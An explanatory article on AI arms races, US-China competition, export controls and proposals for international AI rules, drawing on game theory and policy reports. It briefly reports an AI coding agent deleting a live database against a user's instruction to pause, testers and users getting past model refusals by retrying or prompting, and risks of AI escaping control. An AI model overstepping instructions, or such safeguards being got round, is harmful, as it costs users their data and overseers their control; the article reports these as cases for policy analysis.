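# AI arms races, international regulation and the comparison with climate agreements

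## Why AI rules are an international problem

International AI regulation is governments' effort to agree on common rules for building and using artificial intelligence. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few American companies and a larger number of Chinese ones build models at or near the frontier. Many governments and AI companies say the technology needs common rules, but each fears that accepting a limit will let a rival take the lead. People often call this an AI race or an AI arms race, and many look to older agreements for a way out, especially those on climate change and weapons.

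### Which harms cross borders

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit in Britain, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. The case for international rules is easiest to see for malicious use and malfunctions. In 2025 several companies put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. An epidemic that starts in one country can spread to others, and a cyberattack can come from anywhere with an internet connection.

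AI accidents can cross borders because products in healthcare, finance and education around the world now depend on a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese. A fault in one model can affect every product that depends on it. In July 2025, an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had told it to pause changes. The damage was limited to that company, but it would spread further if the same fault occurred in a model that hospitals or banks in many countries use.

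Loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that people can no longer correct or stop, is the most disputed of these harms. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a Chinese-led group of experts, counts it among the catastrophic risks but says the conditions that could trigger it are poorly understood. The group had a co-lead from Cambridge, but its contributors included people from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, so concern about cross-border risks is not confined to the West. The report leaves out military AI, where rivals have the most reason to distrust each other.

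*Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists the concentration of power among strong actors as a danger alongside chaos caused by weak actors and loss of control. This danger also crosses borders, but unlike the other two, it gives a government that fears another's dominance a reason to get ahead and stay there.

### Why one country's rules are not enough

A government can regulate the companies on its soil and the products on its market, but neither power covers a model that someone trains and uses abroad to do harm in that government's country. Strict national rules may also lead firms to move to countries with looser ones, which Bengio and colleagues describe as regulatory arbitrage.

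Open-weight models make national AI rules even harder to enforce. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run and alter the model, and once a developer publishes them, nobody can recall them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can remove the safeguards, pass copies on, and run them on private machines that the developer can't monitor. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused a few of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. An American law that requires developers to watch for misuse therefore does nothing about a Chinese model on a private server in a third country.

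More than 100 contributors from 13 countries similarly concluded in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that many society-wide risks can be addressed only by coalitions of companies or countries. This does not mean that every AI rule has to be global. Bengio and colleagues point out that coordination limits national sovereignty, can take years of negotiation, and leaves fewer different policies for countries to learn from. They leave open where coordination is needed and what form it should take.

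### Externalities and free riding

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who cause it. Carbon dioxide from a coal plant warms the whole planet, but the plant's owner and customers bear only a small part of the damage. Similarly, an AI company that skips a month of safety testing benefits from the time it saves, but most of the people an undetected flaw might hurt are neither its shareholders nor its customers.

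Externalities between countries tend to produce a collective-action problem, in which all would gain if all cooperated but each has a reason not to. Suppose ten countries can each cut their emissions, and each cut costs the country that makes it 4 units and benefits every one of the ten by 1 unit. If all ten cut, each has a net gain of 6. A country that does not cut while the other nine do gains 9, while a country that cuts alone loses 3.

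A country that sits out in this way is free riding, which means it benefits from other countries' restraint without restraining itself. In AI, a free rider would be a country that lets its developers skip the tests that developers elsewhere carry out. It would still benefit from having fewer dangerous models in the world, and its companies might win customers from more careful competitors.

### Two games

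Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of an AI race. In both, two states, A and B, each decide whether to race or to hold back, for example to do safety testing. The numbers represent how much each state values the outcome, with A's number first. They are illustrative, and only their ranking matters.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is the best result a state can get.

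| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever it believes B will do, and even a sincere promise from B doesn't change that. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by holding back together.

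The stag hunt, also called the trust dilemma, takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the payoff for racing alone, which is 2 instead of 4.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to do whatever it expects B to do, because holding back gives it 3 rather than 2 if B holds back, and racing gives it 1 rather than 0 if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can therefore both last, since neither side gains by changing course alone. Racing is safer, because it guarantees at least 1, while a state that holds back gets nothing if its rival races. A false rumour or a change of government could be enough to start a race that neither side wants. How much trust it takes to prevent this depends on the exact payoffs.

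Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether the payoff for racing alone is nearer 4 or nearer 2. People who think the leader in AI will gain a decisive economic or military advantage will say 4, while those who think a system built in a hurry is likely to fail or escape its makers' control will say 2 or less. An agreement can also change the payoff. If a state that races alone loses 2 through sanctions or lost trade, its payoff drops from 4 to 2, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. This works only if the other side notices the breach, which is why verification (checking that parties keep an agreement) comes up so often in this debate.

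The evidence on how rivals behave is suggestive but does not settle whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Bengio and colleagues describe firms that risk losing market share if they delay a release for more testing, which looks like the prisoner's dilemma. They also write that governments are most strongly drawn away from safety measures when they perceive that other countries are not taking comparable ones. That is closer to the stag hunt, because one side's restraint depends on its beliefs about the other. Real rivals also number more than two, meet repeatedly and choose how fast to go. Formal models of AI races try to capture these complications.

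### Arms race, market competition and finish line

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines AI races to include both developers and "state-like actors" competing for strategic or economic advantage. Most people use the word "race" this way, but it groups together several things that need different remedies.

In an arms race in the strict sense, rivals build up a capability because each fears the other's build-up. If one side credibly stopped, the other would lose its main reason to continue. Armed forces that develop AI-guided weapons against each other fit this description. In *We Need to Prevent a Global AI Arms Race Now* (2023), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Karryl Sagun-Trajano and Benjamin Ang distinguished that military race from a commercial one for technological and economic dominance.

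AI companies compete for revenue and customers, and they would do so even without a foreign threat. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, observes that Chinese AI companies compete as fiercely with one another as with their overseas rivals. A pact that reassured the US and Chinese governments about each other would leave this pressure in place unless its rules also applied to the companies.

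A race to a finish line has an end, after which the winner's lead is decisive. The usual candidate for the line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks and works with some autonomy. If such a line exists, a country a few months behind could lose everything, whereas without one it can live with second place and catch up later. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays that share no single definition of the race. Its editors cite Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, who count five separate races between the United States and China alone.

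In practice, the categories overlap. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A government cannot easily tell whether a rival's new data centre is for commercial or military use, so a commercial boom in one country may prompt its rival to start an arms race in the strict sense.

### Who is competing at the end of 2026

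Gul describes frontier AI as largely a contest among three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Other US companies, including xAI, Meta and Amazon, also build large models. In China, dozens of firms can build them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private.

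Chinese models are some months behind American ones, though estimates of the gap vary with the measure used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an estimate of about eight months for that model from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the newest and shortest estimate, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026.

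A model can be weaker in some areas than its general score suggests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, reported that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, performed significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. All these comparisons also leave out the stronger models that leading companies keep for internal use. Still, a gap of three to eight months is small in political terms. If American companies paused for half a year and nobody else did, they might lose most of their lead.

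### The climate regime

Proposals for global AI rules are often modelled on the climate regime, which consists of several treaties and a scientific body. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assesses the science for governments. The UN framework convention of 1992 sets the general aim and provides for yearly meetings, the Conferences of the Parties (COPs), where states negotiate. Under the convention, states adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries, which the parties had negotiated together. Under the Paris Agreement, which now has over 190 parties, each state sets its own goal, called a nationally determined contribution, and is supposed to make each new one more ambitious than the last. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*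 explains that states are legally required to submit a goal but not to achieve it.

### Four positions

Some argue that the United States and its allies should keep their lead in AI and avoid binding global rules, because such rules would slow them down more than they would slow their rivals. Critics of the race reply that it is self-defeating, since it makes everyone rush and so makes a disaster more likely, even for the winner. Supporters of a global framework want nearly all states to join common rules modeled on climate agreements, a comparison that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made in 2020. Others look to arms control and favor limits verified by inspection, deterrence, or narrow agreements among the few states whose restraint matters most.

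## The case for staying ahead and avoiding binding global rules

The United States government is the most powerful supporter of staying ahead. Supporters argue that AI will determine which countries are rich and strong, and that the leader may keep its lead for a long time. They doubt that anyone can trust China to keep an AI treaty, or check whether it does. In their view, a treaty would therefore hold back only the countries that obey it, and the body in charge of it would be slow and open to Chinese influence. These premises are partly independent, so a good reply to one leaves much of the case unanswered. For example, someone who doubts that a lead would last can still believe that China would cheat.

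### From Paris to the United Nations

Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of the position at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that safety had been the theme of an earlier conference. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, arguing that countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of precautionary rules, which restrict a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm. More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States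 did not.

Vance left some room for cooperation. He said that America wanted partners, and he asked for international rules that would foster AI instead of strangling it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, was blunter at the UN Security Council that September. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes him as "totally" rejecting attempts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he blamed "bureaucracies and centralised control" for standing in the way of a brighter future.

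On 13 September 2026, a day after the head of Anthropic urged the industry to slow down, President Trump told reporters that some guardrails were possible but that "whoever wins with AI wins". ABC7 Chicago's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also thought winning would itself help to deal with the risks.

The fullest argument comes from outside the government, in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. Dodge and Hochberg think the administration is too soft on China and treat any global AI framework as a diversion at best. According to a footnote, Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the middle section, which contains most of their argument about inspection.

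### Does AI decide national power?

Dodge and Hochberg write that a country will need its own cutting-edge AI to be a great power, for economic and military reasons. Their best evidence comes from hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown flaws, one of them 27 years old, across every major operating system and browser. Independent reviewers had checked only about 198 of these by hand, but a state willing to exploit such flaws could do a lot of damage before anyone repaired them. Months earlier, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign against about thirty targets, roughly four of which were breached.

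The spying campaign supports the claim that AI matters for security, but it is weaker support for the claim that leading in AI keeps a country safe. America's lead did not prevent Chinese attackers from using an American model, and stricter access controls might have helped more than a better model.

On the economic side, Vance credited America's success to its open regulatory environment and said the United States would probably receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion that forecasters expected the world to spend on AI in 2028. Light regulation may be part of the reason, though the country also has deep capital markets, leading universities and the main designers of AI chips. But the country that builds the best model may not gain the most from it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have risen by spreading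 general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools and electricity, through their whole economies, and that being first to invent them mattered less. If AI follows that pattern, a country could accept limits on the most advanced models and still grow rich from the ones it has. The military argument would still hold, because a slightly better hacking tool may find a flaw that a rival's tool missed.

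### Would a lead last?

IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) quotes Trump as saying in a July 2026 interview, "I really think whoever's number one is going to really win the race." For that to be true, there has to be something like a finish line, or at least a reason the country in second place can't catch up.

The usual argument for staying ahead is that AI helps to build better AI. Suppose a follower makes the same progress as the leader, seven months later. While capability, on some scale, doubles every seven months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If AI then takes over most of the research and capability doubles every month, the leader ends up 2⁷, or 128, times as capable, although the follower is still only seven months behind. A short delay that was harmless in 2023 could therefore be decisive later. Nobody knows whether progress will speed up this much, but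 a government that sees even a modest chance of it has a reason not to give up a seven-month lead.

The American lead has lasted since 2023 but has stayed narrow, partly because of copying. Dodge and Hochberg themselves think DeepSeek almost certainly trained its models on the outputs of Western ones, against the terms of use. A follower that can learn from the leader's published products does not have to repeat all of the leader's research, so it can close a gap faster than the leader opened it. Keeping the best models private would slow this, but the companies would lose their customers.

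Trump's further point, that winning would help with the risks, depends on what the winner does with its lead. A country that is a year ahead could spend six months on safety tests and still be first. But Dodge and Hochberg recommend going "as quickly as possible", and a country that follows this advice never uses its lead this way.

### Cheating and inspection

Dodge and Hochberg say that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They compare China with Germany, which broke the Treaty of Versailles without serious consequences, and with the Soviet Union, which had a poor record on nuclear agreements. They also consider meaningful verification "almost impossible". An inspector can count missiles, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help to design a protein without any change that an inspector could count. Model weights are also files,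 which people can copy and hide. In the payoff tables of the previous section, a state that holds back while its rival secretly races gets nothing, so this objection would rule out any deal if it were fully correct.

The argument that compliance can't be verified holds well against a treaty that bans particular uses of AI. It is weaker against a treaty that limits large training runs, because these need tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Dodge and Hochberg reply that computing time isn't open to inspection either, and that chips are already smuggled past export controls. Yet they want the United States to control those same chips, including the ones already abroad, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can keep track of them. Export-control officers also have to stop every smuggler without China's help, whereas treaty inspectors would work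 with the host's consent and would only have to notice a violation large enough to matter.

The tools for such inspections are not ready. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told the Security Council in September 2025 that any agreement must be verifiable because countries may not trust each other. In the transcript, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he also says that work on software and hardware verification methods is under way. The lack of ready tools is a good reason not to sign a strict treaty today, but it doesn't justify neglecting that work.

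### Who would obey the rules?

A treaty with identical terms for every country could still restrain the United States and its allies more than China. Dodge and Hochberg argue that treaties are backed by law in the United States and allied countries, so companies there would mostly obey one on AI even if their government preferred that they didn't. The Chinese Communist Party, however, could ensure that Chinese companies ignored the same treaty.

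This argument has some merit, since a free press, whistleblowers and independent courts make a secret American violation harder to hide. But a US president can leave a treaty openly, as Trump did in 2019 with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Beijing can also make companies follow AI rules when it wants to. Since 2023 it has required developers to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public.

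An agreement would therefore depend on whether Beijing wants to comply. Dodge and Hochberg say that China will take part in arms control only as far as its leaders expect an advantage from it. The same could be said of the United States. No higher authority can compel either country, so an agreement between them has to be self-enforcing, with each side staying in because leaving would make it worse off. The claim that China acts in its own interest thus rules out only an agreement that relies on goodwill.

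### Slow bodies and captured ones

Kratsios's complaint about bureaucracy has some support from people who favour international coordination. Bengio and colleagues also warn that such coordination can take years to negotiate. A rule that takes five years to agree could apply to models that nobody uses any more.

A more specific fear is that China would capture an international AI body. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Dodge and Hochberg read this as an attempt to build a body in which Beijing sets the rules, obtains technology from others and delays the leading country. They cite Atoms for Peace as a precedent. President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision occasionally supplied know-how and trained staff to weapons programmes. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also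 published in July 2025, lists countering Chinese influence in international bodies among its aims.

Staying away may make capture easier, though. The UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025 over American objections, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes plans for it to meet every year. A country that boycotts such meetings leaves others to write the text. Axios (2025) also pointed out that the United States may be outside any global agreement on how to deal with an AI disaster. An American government could answer that it can join later or make its own arrangements in a crisis. The richest country in AI could probably do so, but it would have had no part in choosing the procedures.

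Companies can also capture regulation. Vance said in Paris that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should wonder whom it would benefit. He said that small firms already face endless legal costs under the European Union's data-protection law, and that some block European users. A safety test that costs OpenAI very little could indeed ruin a start-up. Lawmakers can avoid much of this by applying a rule only to the largest developers or training runs, where the most serious risks are also likely to appear first.

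### China's reasons for racing

Dodge and Hochberg's account of Chinese motives comes from a rival, and it rests largely on China's conduct in trade disputes and its military plans. Chinese leaders give different reasons. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that China had to rely on itself in AI, including in advanced chips and basic software. This matches the American argument that AI is too important to depend on a rival for it.

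The Chinese government also suspects that limits on AI are a way of keeping China behind. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for international rules, but also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. The timing of American policy helps explain the suspicion. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on security grounds in October 2022, a year before the first AI safety summit, so it was already limiting China's AI when American experts proposed limits for safety reasons.

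Each side fears that a treaty would favour the other. Dodge and Hochberg say that a slowdown would help China because it is behind, while Chinese officials worry that it would hurt China for the same reason. Either can be right, depending on the rule. Suppose the leader is at 100 on some scale, the follower is at 90, and both gain 10 points a year. If a rule caps both at 110, the leader stops after one year and the follower catches up after two. If the rule instead halves their speed, the follower stays 10 points behind and needs two years rather than one to reach 100. If a negotiator proposes to "slow down" without specifying the rule, both governments have a reason to refuse.

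Chinese interest in AI rules therefore has at least two explanations, and Dodge and Hochberg consider only the less flattering one. Beijing's stated reasons still may not be its real ones, since a government that planned to cheat would also speak of fairness and self-reliance.

### Why companies resist limits

Companies have their own reasons to resist, starting with the money they have already spent. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced a $500 billion data-centre project called Stargate in January 2025, although Dodge and Hochberg note that spending has lagged well behind the announcement. AI chips lose their value quickly. If a company buys $10 billion worth and expects them to last five years, they lose about $1 billion in value every six months, whether or not the company trains anything new. A pause in training would delay the better products that were supposed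 to pay for the next purchase, although some of the chips would still be used to serve customers with existing models.

Customers and investors add to the pressure. A business that builds software on one company's model can often switch easily to another's, so a developer that falls behind may lose sales within weeks. Investors can react in a day. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its low-cost R1 model, the chip designer Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for an American company. DeepSeek had reportedly spent under $6 million on training, though that figure left out earlier research and failed experiments.

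A company that slows down alone also puts itself at a disadvantage. This is the same collective-action problem that countries face, so an executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. When the head of Anthropic made his call in September 2026, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with him, but agreeing required nothing of them as long as no one was bound. Companies also have a legal reason to wait for governments, since American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.

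This makes companies' opposition more conditional than opposition based on national security. Dodge and Hochberg would reject a treaty even if it applied equally to every developer, because they expect China to break it. A company that worries about its competitors might welcome the same treaty if someone enforced it.

### Rules at home: the White House Accord

People can oppose global rules and still support some regulation. Trump told CNBC in July 2026 that AI needed some guardrails but as few as possible, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted safety measures that would let the United States keep its edge over China.

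On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the accord as "morally binding", with room for Congress to legislate later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

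The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
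| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for these safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping the Accord |

According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should monitor whether models behave as intended and keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. This is a real safety concern, but the means of addressing it are weak. The companies hire their own auditors, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that missed every deadline would be embarrassed and might anger the president, but it would not have broken a law.

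The government's access to unreleased models is more contentious. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that officials went over the terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in August, and that the companies get confidentiality and intellectual property protection in return.

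Critics doubt that this is as voluntary as it sounds. In the same month as the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and Anthropic withdrew Mythos and Fable from public release until 1 July. The department was supposedly responding to Amazon researchers who had shown that users could get around the models' safeguards with prompts. Dodge and Hochberg, who otherwise favour strict export controls, object that the letter was vague and that no leading language model could meet its standard. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded in October 2026 that the administration had created a licensing system in practice, even though the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

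The domestic rules also complicate the case against international ones. If American companies have to pay for auditors and wait for government tests under rules that Chinese companies don't follow, the United States already has some of the disadvantage that Dodge and Hochberg fear from a treaty. An agreement that made Chinese developers run comparable tests would reduce that disadvantage, if inspectors could confirm that the tests took place.

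### Export controls on chips

Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny advanced AI to China and its partners as broadly as possible. The controls would cover chips, the machines that make them, software, cloud computing and the movement of skilled people. Their large advantage over an agreement is that they don't require China's consent. The United States and its allies hold several chokepoints, steps in the supply chain that a rival can't easily replace, but Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that these will lose half their force in five to ten years. Vance similarly promised in Paris to protect American chips from theft and to "close pathways" to adversaries.

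It is hard to establish how well the policy works, but it certainly has gaps. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that reportedly contained restricted Nvidia chips and may have been bound for China. Reuters examined more than fifty Chinese tender documents and found at least eleven organisations that sought to use restricted chips through cloud services, without importing any hardware. Chinese customers also reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI had barred the country.

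Export controls that some chips evade can still slow a rival by making chips scarcer and more expensive. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was a problem for his company and that money never had been. He had little reason to make American policy look effective. The shortage also limits how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run at once, which matters as much as the quality of their best model if millions of people or AI agents are to use it.

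The gap between the best models gives less support to the policy. Controls have been in force throughout the period covered by Epoch AI's seven-month average, and they have not stopped Chinese developers from coming close, or Meituan from doing without foreign chips. Without the controls, the gap might have been even smaller, or Chinese companies might have kept buying from Nvidia and put less effort into their own chips. The size of the gap therefore does not show whether the controls have worked.

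Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in selling chips to China, sides with the critics. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from about 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years, while local competitors had gained. The administration partly came round to his view in December 2025, when Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters of staying ahead disagree about whether America is safer denying China its chips or keeping China dependent on them.

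The clearest sign of distrust is China's retaliation against American chip controls. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened those controls, China banned exports to it of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. The rivalry predates the controls, since China was already pursuing technological independence in its 2017 plan, but the controls gave its leaders a much stronger reason to speed up that effort and to doubt American talk of shared safety.

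Chip controls could in principle also help bring about an agreement. Washington could offer to relax them if China accepted inspections, and restore them if China cheated, which would make racing alone less attractive. Dodge and Hochberg want the controls to stay whatever China does, which rules out such an offer and means the controls give China no reason to hold back.

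## The case that the race defeats its own purpose

Some critics argue that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that even the winner would probably regret it, whereas people who want to stay ahead in AI assume the winner would be glad to have raced. Other critics say that talk of a race is helping to bring one about. "Superintelligence" here has its older meaning, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. The Trump administration's newer meaning is AI in general.

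### Three dangers on the way to winning

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine what follows from two assumptions made by supporters of a race. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overpower even a nuclear-armed rival. The other is that governments act rationally, put their own survival first and know what superintelligence could do. Without these assumptions there is little reason to hurry. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a similar programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

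The first danger is war. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could strike back. If an American superintelligence could find China's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down all its missiles, China would lose that protection, so it would have a strong reason to act before the system was ready. Katzke and Futerman think it might risk a limited attack on American data centres and chip factories, perhaps by hacking or with conventional weapons, hoping the United States would not answer with a full nuclear strike. They cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly turned to military force.

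They consider three ways the United States could avoid this danger and find problems with each. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, but rivals can watch construction and energy use, and Soviet spies got into even the Manhattan Project. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a country far ahead could use part of its lead for safety tests, since a lead long enough for that may also be long enough to provoke an attack.

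History gives some reason to doubt that a frightened rival would attack. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and it did not go to war to prevent that test, although its leaders knew what the bomb could do. Attacking a country that already has nuclear weapons would be much riskier.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, but they argue that it would be both worse and more likely if AI could give a state a decisive advantage, as supporters of a race assume. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage, so supporters of a race have to expect a sudden leap. That would leave very little time to check that methods of control still worked. If capability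 doubled every month, as in the previous section's example, a method tested on one model would have to work six months later on a model 64 times as capable. Competition would also tempt each side to move people and chips from safety research to building the next model.

The third danger is concentration of power. Many supporters of a race want to protect democracy from Chinese authoritarianism, but a system strong enough to defeat China could also help the few people who controlled it seize power at home. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers, some of whom may refuse an illegal order. Developers would have to deliberately design an AI system to refuse such orders, and the public would have little chance to insist on this if the project were hurried and secret.

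An American could accept all this and still prefer to race. A superintelligence in American hands might leave democracy intact, and most Americans would expect worse from one controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. Concentration of power therefore makes winning less attractive, but not necessarily worse than losing. But the three dangers compound. A country with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each one would avoid all three only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), and it would also have to finish first.

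### From danger to a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman conclude that an informed state would hold back if it expected its rival to do the same, which makes the race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Their payoffs are the same as in the first section's stag hunt, except that mutual restraint is worth 10 instead of 3. The more both sides gain from mutual restraint, the less certain each needs to be that the other will hold back. (The table seems to swap the payoffs for racing alone and holding back alone. As printed, it would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does, which contradicts the text.) Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be hard to hide from inspectors.

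They also explain why a state might race anyway. Suppose the United States could soon build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 per cent. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one instead. That would lead to either loss of control or Chinese domination, which the United States considers equally bad. Stopping is then twice as likely to end in disaster as racing, so a government that cares only about its own survival races. The decision would reverse if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese breakthrough to 5 per cent, or if evidence showed that the risk of losing control was 30 per cent. Much of the argument about racing depends on these two probabilities, which nobody knows how to measure reliably.

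### The risk of losing the race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that a race makes war and loss of control more likely. The third risk they identify is that the United States might lose. If China is not yet trying hard to build superintelligence, an American sprint could persuade it to start, and the United States could then lose to a rival it had created. They give less attention to concentration of power, which they raise as an objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would allow time for safety work.

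Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack to stop a superintelligence project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over a few data centres that look harmless. They worry more about accidents and misjudgements. Military AI leaves less time for decisions in a crisis, and a weaker state might let software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI capability is also hard to measure, so two governments could enter a confrontation with each expecting to win. These dangers seem more plausible than a planned attack because they don't require either government to believe in superintelligence. They would be greatest in an existing dispute, such as the one over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.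 The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also warns that treating AI as a zero-sum contest could make a war over Taiwan more likely.

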